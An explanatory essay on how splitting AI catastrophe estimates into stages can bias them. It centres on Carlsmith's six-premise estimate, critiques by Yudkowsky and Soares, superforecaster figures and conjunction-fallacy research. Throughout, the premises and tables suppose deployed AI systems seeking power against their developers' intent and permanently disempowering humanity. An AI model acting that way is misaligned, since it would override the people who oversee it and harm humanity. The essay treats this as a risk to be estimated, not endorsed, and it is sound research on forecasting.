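# Granularity-invariance checks and other safeguards for stage-based AI risk estimates

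## How stage-based risk estimates work and how they go wrong

Analysts make a stage-based estimate by splitting the path to an outcome into stages, giving each stage a probability, and multiplying the probabilities. They use this method for events that have never happened, such as a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) that kills humanity or permanently takes control out of human hands. A direct estimate instead gives the final outcome a single probability, without splitting the path. The two estimates should agree, but often they do not. Changing the granularity, meaning how finely the analyst splits the path, can change the answer even when the evidence stays the same. Decomposition bias is the error in the final estimate that comes from the split rather than the evidence.

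### The chain rule

The multiplication rests on the chain rule of probability. For three events it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

P(B|A) is a conditional probability, the probability of B given that A has happened. By definition, it equals P(A and B) divided by P(A). Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the rule for two events. Treating "A and B" as a single event and repeating the step adds C. The derivation does not assume that the events are independent, and it extends to any number of stages, as long as no combination of earlier stages has probability zero.

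Because the rule is a theorem, a stage-based estimate can go wrong only if the inputs are wrong or the analyst misinterprets the product. The product is the probability that every listed stage happens, which may be smaller than the probability of the outcome.

The theorem also implies that granularity should not affect the estimate. Suppose stage B consists of two steps, B1 and B2. Then P(B|A) = P(B1|A) × P(B2|A and B1), so replacing one factor with two does not change the product. A person with perfectly coherent probabilities would therefore get the same answer from two stages as from sixty.

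### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a much-discussed estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asked how likely it is that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. His argument concerns what he calls APS systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power (such as research, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He gave each premise a probability conditional on all the earlier ones. The running product in the last column is the author's own arithmetic.

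| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
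| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss in what human civilisation could become | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. Each figure depends heavily on his judgment. He gives the second premise a 20% chance of being false, mostly because collections of specialised systems might do work that seems to require a planning agent. On the third, he expects full alignment to be very difficult, but he is much less sure that safe-enough systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that anybody would want to deploy, given testing, liability and regulation. He sets the fourth figure higher because, if the second and third premises are true, incentives are strong and safe systems are much harder to build, so some less cautious actor will probably deploy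 an unsafe one. He sets the fifth lower because a trillion dollars of damage (about six Hurricane Katrinas, by his count) falls far short of ending human control.

He asked readers to treat the numbers as tentative. When he assigned low-end and high-end probabilities to the premises, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

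In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the total to more than 10%, without new figures for the six premises. Small increases are enough to bring the product to 10%. For example, each of the first five figures could be multiplied by about 1.14, so that 65% becomes 74%, 80% becomes 91% and 40% becomes 46% (the author's illustration). A shorter version of the report, released in 2023, repeats "greater than 10%". Carlsmith's latest statement is in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, from November 2025, when he was about to join the AI company Anthropic. It gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology would destroy humanity's entire future. That figure has no 2070 deadline or list of premises, so it is a looser claim than the 5%. The six figures from 2021 remain the last full set, and they are useful below more as a worked example than as a current forecast.

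### Four sources of error

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the field of AI alignment, gave the standard criticism of such estimates in a 2016 Facebook post. He used the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for listing several stages on the way to an event, assigning each a probability, multiplying them, and presenting the small result as a finding. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 forecast that Donald Trump would not win the Republican nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on Arbital, a reference site for mathematics and AI alignment, restates the argument and separates its parts. Carlsmith knew the criticism and listed three worries about his own method. People may fail to imagine updating on the earlier premises, the result may depend on the number of premises, and the conclusion may be true even if some premises are false. These correspond respectively to weak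 conditioning, the pull toward the middle and missing routes. The Arbital page adds that people may be tempted to choose the stages with an answer in mind.

**Weak conditioning** is revising a later stage's probability too little on the assumption that the earlier stages happened. In the extreme case, the analyst makes no revision and multiplies unconditional probabilities. Suppose, as an invented example, that two stages both depend on whether a technical problem is hard, and that hard and easy are equally likely. Each stage has a 90% chance of happening if the problem is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each stage's unconditional probability is therefore 50%, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But if the first stage happens, the problem is probably hard, so the probability of the second rises to 82% and the correct probability of both is 41%. An analyst who revises the second stage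 only halfway, from 50% to 66%, gets 33%.

The halfway case is the most worrying because people can make this mistake even after being warned. According to Arbital, someone who knows the chain rule can still update less on an imagined surprise than on a real one. The surprise would have some explanation, and that explanation would affect the probability of every later stage. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post gave the example of an estimate of about 3% that preservation goes well for a person frozen after death in the hope of later revival. If preservation did go well, perhaps the practice had become large and successful, which would make most of the remaining ways to fail less likely too. The model has some thirty separate probabilities, too many for anyone to find every such explanation and adjust all the later stages for it.

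Weak conditioning lowers the product when earlier stages make later ones more likely, which is the usual case in AI risk models, and raises it when they make later ones less likely. Carlsmith's fifth premise involves both effects. Damage on the scale of a trillion dollars would be evidence that the systems are dangerous and that early precautions had failed, so an analyst who neglects this evidence will estimate too low. Such damage would also tend to set off recalls, new laws and bans, and neglecting that response makes the estimate too high.

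**The pull toward the middle** is the tendency to state probabilities closer to 50% than one's evidence supports. On a single question it may do little harm, but multiplication compounds it. Suppose that the true probability of an outcome is 30%, that the analyst divides the path into n equally likely stages, and that the pull shrinks every figure's distance from 50% by three tenths:

stated figure = 0.5 + 0.7 × (true figure − 0.5)

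The true figure for each stage is then the nth root of 0.3. The results below are the author's own illustration.

| Stages | True figure per stage | Stated figure per stage | Product of stated figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 67% | 62% | 24% |
| 6 | 82% | 72% | 14% |
| 12 | 90% | 78% | 5% |

The analyst has the same evidence and the same mild habit of caution in every row, yet the answer falls by a factor of seven. The formula turns even a certainty into 85%, so each added stage cuts the product by at least 15%, and with enough stages it approaches zero. No single figure looks strange, because saying 78% where 90% is right would strike most people as modest. Yudkowsky thought the danger was greatest for readers who have studied overconfidence, because they have learned to distrust a figure like 90%.

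The direct estimate in the first row is also wrong, and it is too high. For an outcome whose true probability is 5%, the same formula gives 18.5% in one step and 3.6% in six, so the split estimate is much closer. A direct estimate is therefore not a neutral standard for judging a product of stage estimates.

The formula raises any figure below 50%, which limits how much the pull can explain in Carlsmith's case, since two of his six figures are 40%. Reversing the formula for all six, and counting the 95% as a certainty because the formula never yields more than 85%, raises his product from 5.1% to 6.0% (again the author's own illustration). That correction is small compared with his later move to over 10%. Carlsmith himself described a more one-sided bias, a general reluctance to give any premise a very high probability. This reluctance can only lower the product, and it would mainly affect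 his 80% and 95%.

**Missing routes** are ways to reach the outcome that skip one or more of the listed stages. Even if all the inputs are right, it is an error to read the product as the probability of the outcome, because the full probability is the product plus the probability that the outcome occurs while at least one stage fails. Carlsmith says his product is a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070. Somebody might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. A developer might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that nobody found attractive. Systems that don't meet the APS definition might seek power anyway. He would add "maybe" a percentage point or two for all this, and calls the adjustment unprincipled. He also thought the gap was modest, because learning that one of the premises was false would leave him far less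 worried. The size of the gap depends on which premises are listed. A premise that every version of the outcome must satisfy, such as the fifth, excludes no routes, but some routes can bypass the second and third premises.

**Selective splitting** is choosing the number or wording of stages to push the answer up or down. Arbital describes a motivated sceptic who lists more stages to get a smaller probability. Splitting can raise a risk estimate just as easily. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI alignment, imagines someone who splits humanity's survival by calendar year. The person knows little about 2093, thinks a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI that year sounds reasonable, and says the same for every other year of the century. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 37% chance of survival, and so a 63% chance of catastrophe.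 Nobody argued for the 63%, which results from splitting survival into a hundred stages rather than catastrophe into six.

The wording of a question can shift a risk estimate even when nobody intends it to. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticizes Carlsmith's framing of the task as avoiding a catastrophe. The reviewer would instead have asked how humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and suspects that Carlsmith's framing leads both author and readers to lower estimates. Under Carlsmith's framing, several things must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, whereas under the reviewer's, several things must go right for humanity to be safe. Both are legitimate descriptions of the same future, so the choice between them should not change the probability.

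### Whether it is a fallacy at all

Yudkowsky therefore advised others against stage-based reasoning, which he said he had never used himself. Arbital quotes him calling it a "doomed methodology". The reply is that the criticism concerns how people choose the probability for each stage, although the word "fallacy" makes it sound like a flaw in the multiplication.

Yudkowsky had cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics as an egregious case. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities had been conditional all along, and that he had noted this in a footnote. He had wanted cryonics to work, had decided in advance how high the probability must be for him to sign up, and knew of no other route to revival likely enough to matter. But he conceded that it is really hard to imagine that several surprising things have already happened, and that this is a reason to take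 such predictions less seriously. His first model also had so many categories of "other" failure that together they came to a 75% chance of failing, an instance of decomposition bias that he caught himself and later corrected.

Kaufman's positive evidence was the conversion funnel, the chain of steps from seeing an offer to buying. Businesses estimate a rate for each step and multiply, and he reports that this does far better than guessing the overall rate. A former participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled in a discussion of Kaufman's Facebook post that the top forecasters used the same approach all the time, and a commenter quoted this under Yudkowsky's post. The funnel is good evidence that multiplication works when a business can measure its inputs. It is weaker evidence for a chain like Carlsmith's, where no one has observed even one complete passage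 through the stages. The forecasters' case is closer, because they also have to guess, but it rests on a recollection in a comment thread, not a controlled comparison. The evidence against the method was also thin, consisting of one political forecast that turned out badly and one cryonics estimate that nobody can score yet. Given that record, Kaufman was right to ask for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy.

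Carlsmith also defends stage-based estimates by arguing that an argument with few premises, or a direct forecast of the conclusion, can hide how much the conclusion requires. Someone asked only whether AI will disempower humanity may picture one vivid sequence of events and overlook that it requires incentives, a failure of alignment, a bad decision to deploy and a failed response. Some outcomes do depend on many conditions, and a low probability is then correct. He adds that finding a bias in one method does not show that another is better. To begin addressing the worry that the number of premises affects the estimate, he put shorter versions of his argument in an appendix and tried to keep his probabilities consistent across them.

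The dispute continued when the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, reviewing a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superintelligence, used five stages to estimate a 2.6% chance of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI. Stated as steps toward disaster, his figures are 90% that someone builds superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to align them, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that no near miss leads to a shutdown, and 80% that the AI can then defeat humanity. He knew of the multiple-stage fallacy and said that he was explicitly conditioning on each earlier failure. Harms replied that telling oneself this does not protect against the fallacy, and argued that he had conditioned too weakly, left out routes to disaster and chosen middling probabilities.

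The last of those charges fits badly, at least on the simple formula above. Three of the five figures are below 50%, so a pull toward the middle would have raised them, and undoing it lowers the estimate to about 1.5% (the author's own illustration). If 2.6% is far too low, the three middle figures must be much too low, either because alignment failures go together more than the blogger allowed or because he is too hopeful about training. You can't tell from the product whether the problem is faulty conditioning or an ordinary disagreement about AI. Much of the dispute over Carlsmith's number is similarly ambiguous. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, calls 5% "much too low", which someone could believe without objecting to multiplying the stage probabilities.

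The theorem holds, so the remaining criticism is that people who split a pathway into stages tend to estimate the stages badly and err in a predictable direction. Whether they do may depend on the kind of question.

### Six safeguards

In a granularity-invariance check, the analyst estimates the same outcome with fewer and with more stages to see whether the answers agree. Asking for explicitly conditional probabilities makes the analyst imagine that each earlier stage has happened before judging the next. An analyst who works in odds, the probability for an event divided by the probability against it, starts with one figure and multiplies it up or down for each piece of evidence instead of using a chain of percentages. Adding other routes to the model accounts for catastrophes that skip a listed stage. Matching the level of detail across compared pathways keeps one danger from looking smaller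 than another only because it has been divided into more stages. A correlated Monte Carlo model repeatedly samples uncertain stage probabilities and lets them be high or low together, as they would be if they shared a cause.

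## Estimating the same pathway with fewer and with more stages

A granularity-invariance check compares estimates of the same outcome that use different numbers of stages. If the estimates differ even though the evidence is the same, at least one contains an error, but the comparison alone does not show which.

### What agreement requires

An analyst who merges stages A and B into one must give the merged stage a probability of P(A) × P(B|A), by the chain rule. For example, Carlsmith put the probability that deployed systems would do more than a trillion dollars of damage at 65%, and the probability that their power-seeking would grow until it disempowered humanity, if they did, at 40%. His estimate for the two as a single stage should therefore be 26%.

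Splitting works in reverse. He could divide the 40% premise into two steps: attempts to shut the systems down fail, and the systems then overpower everybody. He can give the steps any probabilities that multiply to 40%. If the first is 60%, the second must be 67%. These figures, like the 26%, are the author's own illustration.

Dropping a stage is easy to confuse with merging. Merging A and B still requires both to happen, while deleting A and keeping B also counts cases in which B happens without A. Because P(B) can't be smaller than P(A and B), an estimate made by deleting a stage can be higher than the original without being incoherent, but it should never be lower.

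The one-stage version needs the same care because it can be worded in two ways. The probability of "a catastrophe in which every listed stage happens" must equal the product of the stage probabilities, but the probability of "a catastrophe by any path" may exceed that product by the probability of catastrophe through other paths. Eli Lifland, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave 30% for the six-premise argument and 35–40% for any existential catastrophe that AI brings about. These estimates are consistent because the second includes more paths.

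### Running the check

A workable procedure has five steps.

1. Fix the wording of the outcome, including the deadline, the systems that count and the amount of harm. Copy it unchanged into every version.
2. Write a version with six or more stages, then merge its stages to make a three-stage and a one-stage version. Each coarse stage then covers a known group of fine ones.
3. Give the versions to different people at random, or to the same people weeks apart and in varying order.
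4. Multiply each person's stage figures together before taking any average or median across people.
5. Compare the totals, then compare each coarse stage with the product of the fine stages it covers.

The last comparison helps locate errors. A single stage can make two totals differ by a factor of three, and two totals can also agree because errors in different stages cancel out.

Both options in step 3 have drawbacks. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave totals from 0.00002% to more than 77%, so if an analyst gives each version to a different handful of people, the gap between the totals will mostly reflect who was in each group. Asking the same people twice removes that problem, but they may remember their first answer, and their opinions drift, as Carlsmith's did with his mood. It would help to have some participants answer an identical version twice. If the totals from two different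 versions are no further apart than the totals from two sittings with the same version, the analyst has no evidence of decomposition bias.

Rounding also adds noise, since most people state probabilities to the nearest five or ten percentage points. If each of Carlsmith's six figures could be off by up to 2.5 points, the product could lie anywhere from 3.9% to 6.6% (the author's own arithmetic). Rounding can also bias estimates near certainty. For example, a stage with a 95% chance divides into two equal steps of about 97.5%. Someone who rounds to the nearest five points has to call each step 95% or 100%, and choosing 95% for both lowers the estimate for the whole stage to about 90%.

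### Carlsmith's three-premise version

Carlsmith ran a small check of this kind in the appendix to his report, restating his argument in three premises instead of six. The table shows each premise of the shorter version next to the matching premises of the longer one. The author calculated the products.

| Three-premise version, by 2070 | Figure | Matching premises in the longer version | Their product |
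|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | The same premise (65%) | 65% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy | 35% | Strong incentives to build APS systems (80%); safe systems are much harder to build (40%) | 32% |
| Deployed unsafe systems disempower humanity, and this is an existential catastrophe | 20% | A trillion dollars of damage (65%); disempowerment (40%); existential catastrophe (95%) | 24.7% |
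| Total | 4.55% | | 5.14% |

Carlsmith reports both totals as about 5%, and at that precision they agree. A closer look turns up a small inconsistency.

The shorter version drops the premise about strong incentives. In a footnote Carlsmith explains that this is why he lowered the alignment premise from 40% to 35%. Without strong incentives, he expects that fewer unsafe systems would look attractive enough to deploy. The adjustment is coherent. If x is the probability that safe systems are much harder to build when strong incentives are absent, then:

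35% = (80% × 40%) + (20% × x)

This gives x = 15%, which fits his explanation.

The shorter version's last figure fits less well. If APS systems can be built, the six-premise figures put the probability of catastrophe at 32% × 24.7%, or 7.9%. Every one of those catastrophes also satisfies the shorter version, which only drops the premise about incentives. So 35% times its last figure must be at least 7.9%, which means the last figure must be at least 22.6%. It would be exactly 22.6% only if no catastrophe could happen without strong incentives, and 24.7% if unsafe systems were equally dangerous with or without them. Carlsmith used 20%, so his total was lower than the six-premise total when it should have been the same or higher.

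This is Carlsmith's own arithmetic, and it would be unfair to make much of the gap, which is within rounding. If he had meant 39% when he wrote 40% for the alignment premise in the longer version, the minimum for the last figure would fall to 22.0%, which rounds to 20% at the nearest five. The direction of the gap is still mildly interesting, because the percentage point or two he would have added for missing routes covered, among other things, dangerous systems built without strong incentives. Some of that extra probability belongs in the three-premise version, but none of it appears there.

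Carlsmith and Nate Soares disagreed partly over whether this near-agreement clears Carlsmith of decomposition bias. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares worried that Carlsmith's number came mostly from the method. He proposed a rule of thumb that people trying to look reasonably uncertain about every step give each one about 50%, so an argument with n steps ends up near 1 in 2ⁿ. Six steps give 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%.

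Under Soares's rule, the three-premise total in the appendix should be about eight times the six-premise total if the number of steps were driving the answer. It is actually about a ninth smaller. This would be good evidence against Soares's diagnosis if Carlsmith had produced the two versions independently. But he tried to keep them consistent, and although that is a sensible way to tidy up his own views, it makes the comparison a poor test of them. He says the exercise probably does little against bias, especially since he had "gotten used to thinking in terms of the six premises", though he found the cross-checking "at least somewhat helpful".

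So the appendix shows that one person can hold both sets of figures with only a slight strain, but not what he would have said if he had met the short version first. He thought that expanding the argument into many more premises might be valuable, because it could expose further conditions hidden in the six, but he did not attempt it. By Soares's rule, the strain should be greatest in a longer version. A coherent twelve-premise version would need an average figure of about 78% per premise to stay at 5%, compared with 61% for six (the author's own arithmetic).

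The check also requires deciding which versions of an argument to include. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argued that arguments have a "true conjunctiveness" that a good formulation should capture. For example, a prediction that somebody will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them contains several unlikely events, and combining them into one stage would not improve it. Carlsmith thought the underlying AI argument has at least two stages, since AI has to arrive and everyone has to die as a result, and that three is already close to the minimum. He therefore rejected any suggestion that the three-premise version had been padded to lower the estimate.

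Carlsmith may well be right about that, but the check doesn't depend on it, because the probabilities for even an ugly or artificial set of stages must multiply to the same total, provided the stages are clear enough to estimate. His point does affect whether people can estimate them. One commenter on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* felt that splitting up the premises had not helped their intuitions. If a person has no separate evidence about two halves of a stage, their figures for the halves will be noisier than their figure for the whole, and the check will partly measure that noise.

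### Two estimates that changed with the split

Soares also ran the check on himself, and his estimate changed with the number of stages. He gave Carlsmith's three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of about 77%. Most of his remaining hope was that AI would take longer to arrive than he expected. He thought even 77% was too low, because he suspected that his hurried figures had not allowed enough for the multiple-stage effect, and because he put some further probability on catastrophes that violate one of the three conditions.

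He then guessed that the six-premise version would give him an even lower estimate. His off-the-cuff probabilities, to the nearest five percentage points, were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%.

Comparing the figures stage by stage suggests that only part of the eight-point drop comes from using more stages (the arithmetic is the author's own). Soares was certain that strong incentives would exist, so assuming them should not change how hard he thinks alignment is. The alignment premise is therefore effectively the same question in both versions, but he answered 95% in one and 90% in the other. With 95% in both, his six-premise total would have been 73%, so about half of the drop comes from this difference in his answers.

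Only the other half comes from splitting. In the short version he gave the final step, from unsafe systems to catastrophe, a single estimate of 95%. In the long version he divided it into three steps of 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 90%. Rounding to multiples of five would produce a difference of a few points, but so would a reluctance to write 97% or 98%. He was also one person, working in one sitting and looking for an effect he already believed in. His result illustrates well how the bias could arise, but it is weak evidence of how large the bias usually is.

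Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who also reviewed the report, had a bigger gap between his stage estimates and his total. His six figures were 77%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 98%, which multiply to 44% (the author's own arithmetic), but his total was 65%. He left the gap knowingly, explaining in the discussion under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that his real view was more pessimistic than the product of his six stages, for reasons to do with the multiple-stage fallacy.

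That is an odd position to hold for long. If the 65% is his estimate for catastrophes that satisfy all six premises, it implies that at least one of his conditional figures is too low, and he could raise it. If the 65% also covers catastrophes outside the premises, part of the gap may not be an error. His numbers fit either reading, so forecasters need to settle the outcome's wording before they start estimating.

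Most of the other reviews offer no independent second estimate to compare. Nine reviewers gave a figure for each of the six premises and a total. Except for Kokotajlo's, each total is the product of the reviewer's six figures or very close to it, presumably because the reviewers multiplied, as the format encouraged. A total calculated this way automatically agrees with the stages, so it doesn't show what the reviewer would have answered if asked directly.

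### Good Judgment's superforecasters

Open Philanthropy, then Carlsmith's employer, funded a project at the forecasting company Good Judgment that produced a larger set of figures. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, separately reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave a probability for each premise and for the whole. Ten of them counted as AI experts. Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform, where the forecasters could challenge one another and revise their forecasts, and other superforecasters added their own. After a last round of updates in May 2023, the company took the median of everyone's latest forecast.

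The forecasts are now several years old, but this section is about how the figures fit together. The author calculated the products in the table.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
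| More than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Total that the forecasters gave | about 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The gap between the forecasters' total and the product of their stage medians changed direction between the rounds, although the number of premises stayed at six. In the middle column, the product is about three times the total. In the last column, the total is about five times the product, which someone who already believed that splitting lowers estimates could take for confirmation.

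Part of the explanation is that the product of the stage medians can differ from the median of the forecasters' totals. In an invented example, three forecasters judge a two-stage path. One gives 20% for the first stage and 90% for the second, another gives 20% and 20%, and the third gives 90% and 20%. Their totals are 18%, 4% and 18%, so the median total is 18%. But the median for each stage is 20%, and the product of those medians is 4%. Each forecaster is coherent, yet the product of the medians is too low by a factor of more than four. This is the reason for multiplying each person's figures before combining estimates across people.

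In September 2022, 13 of the 21 forecasters gave a total equal or very close to the product of their own six figures, by the author's arithmetic, so they had most likely multiplied, as the earlier reviewers had. Four more gave answers that can't be clearly compared with the product, such as "20% or around 0%".

That leaves four forecasters with a definite gap between their total and the product of their six figures. One gave a total lower than the product, at 12% against 16%. The other three gave higher totals: 5% against 2.8%, 5% against 0.007%, and 15% against 0.4%. In the last two cases, where the gap is very large, the total is identical to the forecaster's figure for the disempowerment premise. That looks more like a misreading of one question than a bias from splitting, although this can't be confirmed from the figures. Four cases, two of them doubtful, are too few to estimate a typical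 effect.

In its survey, Good Judgment told the forecasters about the worry that an argument with many premises biases people toward low numbers. It then asked whether their product differed from the probability they would have given directly to a catastrophe by 2070 in worlds where all six premises are true, and in which direction. The wording is right because it holds the outcome fixed. But the forecasters answered after working through the six premises, when it was hard to know what they would have said otherwise.

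The second part of the project came closer to an independent direct estimate, but it used a different outcome. Forecasters estimated the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with human-level ability across the board, will exist by certain dates. They then estimated the probability that, if AGI exists by 2070, losing control of it will drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail its future potential by 2200. The medians in May 2023 were 40% for AGI by 2070 and 6% for the catastrophe given AGI by then. Their product is about 2.4%.

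Compared with the 1% total for Carlsmith's argument, or the 0.2% product, this looks like another failure of invariance. But the questions differ in several ways, and nearly all the differences shift the estimate in the same direction.

- The AGI question allows until 2200 for the catastrophe to happen, which is 130 years longer than Carlsmith's deadline.
- It requires no strong incentives, no special difficulty in building safe systems and no trillion dollars of damage along the way, so it includes routes that his premises leave out.
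- The two questions concern different systems. The same forecasters gave 80% to APS systems by 2070 and only 40% to AGI, so they must have regarded AGI as the harder thing to build, and they may have thought it more dangerous too.
- Carlsmith's last premise asks separately whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which is partly a moral judgment, and the May median was only 40%. In the AGI question that judgment is part of the definition of the outcome.

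If every catastrophe in Carlsmith's sense would also count under the AGI question, the 2.4% and the 1% are consistent only if a little under three fifths of the larger figure comes from the years after 2070 or from routes outside his premises. That is easy to believe. If the 0.2% product is the better summary of the six-premise view, the share rises to about nine tenths, which is harder to believe but not impossible, given the extra 130 years. (These shares are this report's own rough calculations.) The comparison therefore can't show that the forecasters were incoherent. To test that, Good Judgment would have had to ask one group about Carlsmith's six premises and another group a single question about catastrophes that satisfy all six by 2070.

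### How the check can mislead

Anchoring can make the two estimates agree when they should not. People who remember their first total tend to adjust the second set of figures until its total is close to the first. In a hypothetical case, someone would give 4% on a six-stage version and 12% on a three-stage version if she did each without remembering the other. If she does the six-stage version first and then moves three quarters of the way toward the total she remembers, her three-stage answer will be 6%. Her two answers then differ by a factor of 1.5 instead of 3, and the remaining difference could be mistaken for noise.

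Varying the order helps to expose anchoring. If half the participants start with six stages and half with three, anchoring will make each person's two answers similar, while the two groups' answers will still differ. Each person's first answer can't be anchored on the second, so the analyst can compare only the first answers across groups. The drawback is that this compares different people, whose estimates differ for many reasons besides the number of stages.

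Honest agreement between versions can also rest on an error they all share. All of Carlsmith's versions begin with a 65% chance that APS systems become possible by 2070. If the right figure was 90%, both of his totals were too low by the same proportion, and merging and splitting premises would not have revealed the error. His disempowerment premise may be a real example. When Soares argued that few systems would be capable of a trillion dollars of damage yet incapable of killing everyone, Carlsmith replied that he had "been thinking for a bit" about revising his 40% to reflect a closer link between the two. His three-premise version had given no sign of this. Its last figure merges the damage and disempowerment premises, so a closer link between them should have pushed it above 24.7%, but he had put it at 20%.

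Some distortions pass the check. Suppose a person follows a fixed rule f, stating f(p) when the true probability is p. The check compares f(p × q), the figure for a merged stage, with f(p) × f(q), the product for two separate stages. The pull toward the middle fails, which is why the answer fell as stages were added in the earlier illustration of a true 30% risk. But any rule of the form f(p) = pᵏ passes, because pᵏ × qᵏ = (p × q)ᵏ. In an example constructed for this report, k = 1.5 and the true risk is again 30%. A single-stage estimate gives 16%. With three equal stages of 67%, the person states 55% for each, and the product is again 16%. The two answers match, but both are only about half the true risk. Among continuous rules that never turn a possible event into an impossible one, only these power rules pass for every split.

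The opposite failure is to mistake an effect of wording for an effect of splitting. The superforecasters' AGI question is a conspicuous case, but changing a few words can be enough. A version with fewer stages almost always needs new sentences, and "disempowers nearly all of humanity" and "takes over" might bring quite different scenarios to mind. An analyst can measure the effect of wording by adding a control, a reworded version with the same number of stages. If rewording moves the answer as much as splitting does, the change can't be attributed to splitting.

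Carlsmith's appendix has something close to such a control. He restated both versions of his argument positively, as reasons why humanity would be fine, to counter people's tendency to think low probabilities are more virtuous, whatever the claim. Both positive versions give about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. But each figure in them is 100% minus the corresponding figure in the negative version, so the totals had to match. Soares objected that the positive versions don't correct for the number of stages either. They give humanity several separate chances to escape, and a person who puts around 50% on each will estimate the total chance of escape at about 7 in 8 with three of them and 63 in 64 with six. The chance of catastrophe is then about 1 in 8 or 1 in 64, the same as in the negative version. A useful control would need new figures from someone who had not seen the old ones.

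## Which estimate to trust when the splits disagree

Suppose a six-stage version of a risk estimate gives 4% and a three-stage version gives 12%. Experiments give reasons to doubt both. The three-stage estimate may be too high, because people tend to overestimate the probability of a combination of events when they judge it as a whole. The six-stage estimate may be too low if most of its stages are likely, because people who judge one yes-or-no stage after another may drift toward 50% on each.

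### Errors in judging the whole

In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) had people choose between a gamble on a single simple event and a gamble on a series of them. The choices implied that people overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. In both cases, their estimates stayed too close to the probability of a single event. For example, if a bag is 90% red marbles and each marble is replaced after it is drawn, the chance of drawing seven reds in a row is 48%. Someone whose estimate stays near 90% will prefer that bet to a coin toss, although the coin toss is slightly more likely to win.

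The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied a more extreme error, the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate "A and B" as more probable than B alone. They asked one group of policy experts how likely it was that, in the following year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would break off diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union. The average answer was 4%. Another group, asked only about the break in relations, gave an average of 1%. The invasion supplies a reason for the break, so the longer story is easier to believe. Carlsmith raised a similar worry about direct forecasts of AI catastrophe. Splitting a forecast into stages offers some protection, because the product of the stage probabilities can't exceed any one of them.

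*Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2017) reports that people commit the conjunction fallacy at rates of 80% or more for some events and very low rates for others. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013), people who were given more experience with the component events made estimates for the combinations that followed the correct values more closely but were still too high. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, compared repeated events with unique ones, and causally linked events with unlinked ones, and concluded that people use different strategies in different situations. An analyst therefore can't take the size of the error from one of these experiments and subtract it from a direct estimate of AI risk.

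The marble example also makes splitting look more reliable than it is for AI risk, because each draw is known to have a 90% chance and multiplying gives the right answer. An analyst of AI risk has to guess the stage probabilities too.

### Errors in judging many stages

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that people's probabilities are biased toward an equal split among the events a question lists, which is called partition dependence. They suggest that people typically start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, they found the bias for both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis were also susceptible.

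A stage either happens or does not, so an equal share for each outcome is 50%. Partition dependence would therefore produce the pull toward the middle. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a stated probability as a weighted mix of the support for the event and a prior belief. If the prior belief is equal shares and has a weight of 30%, their model gives the formula used earlier to illustrate the pull.

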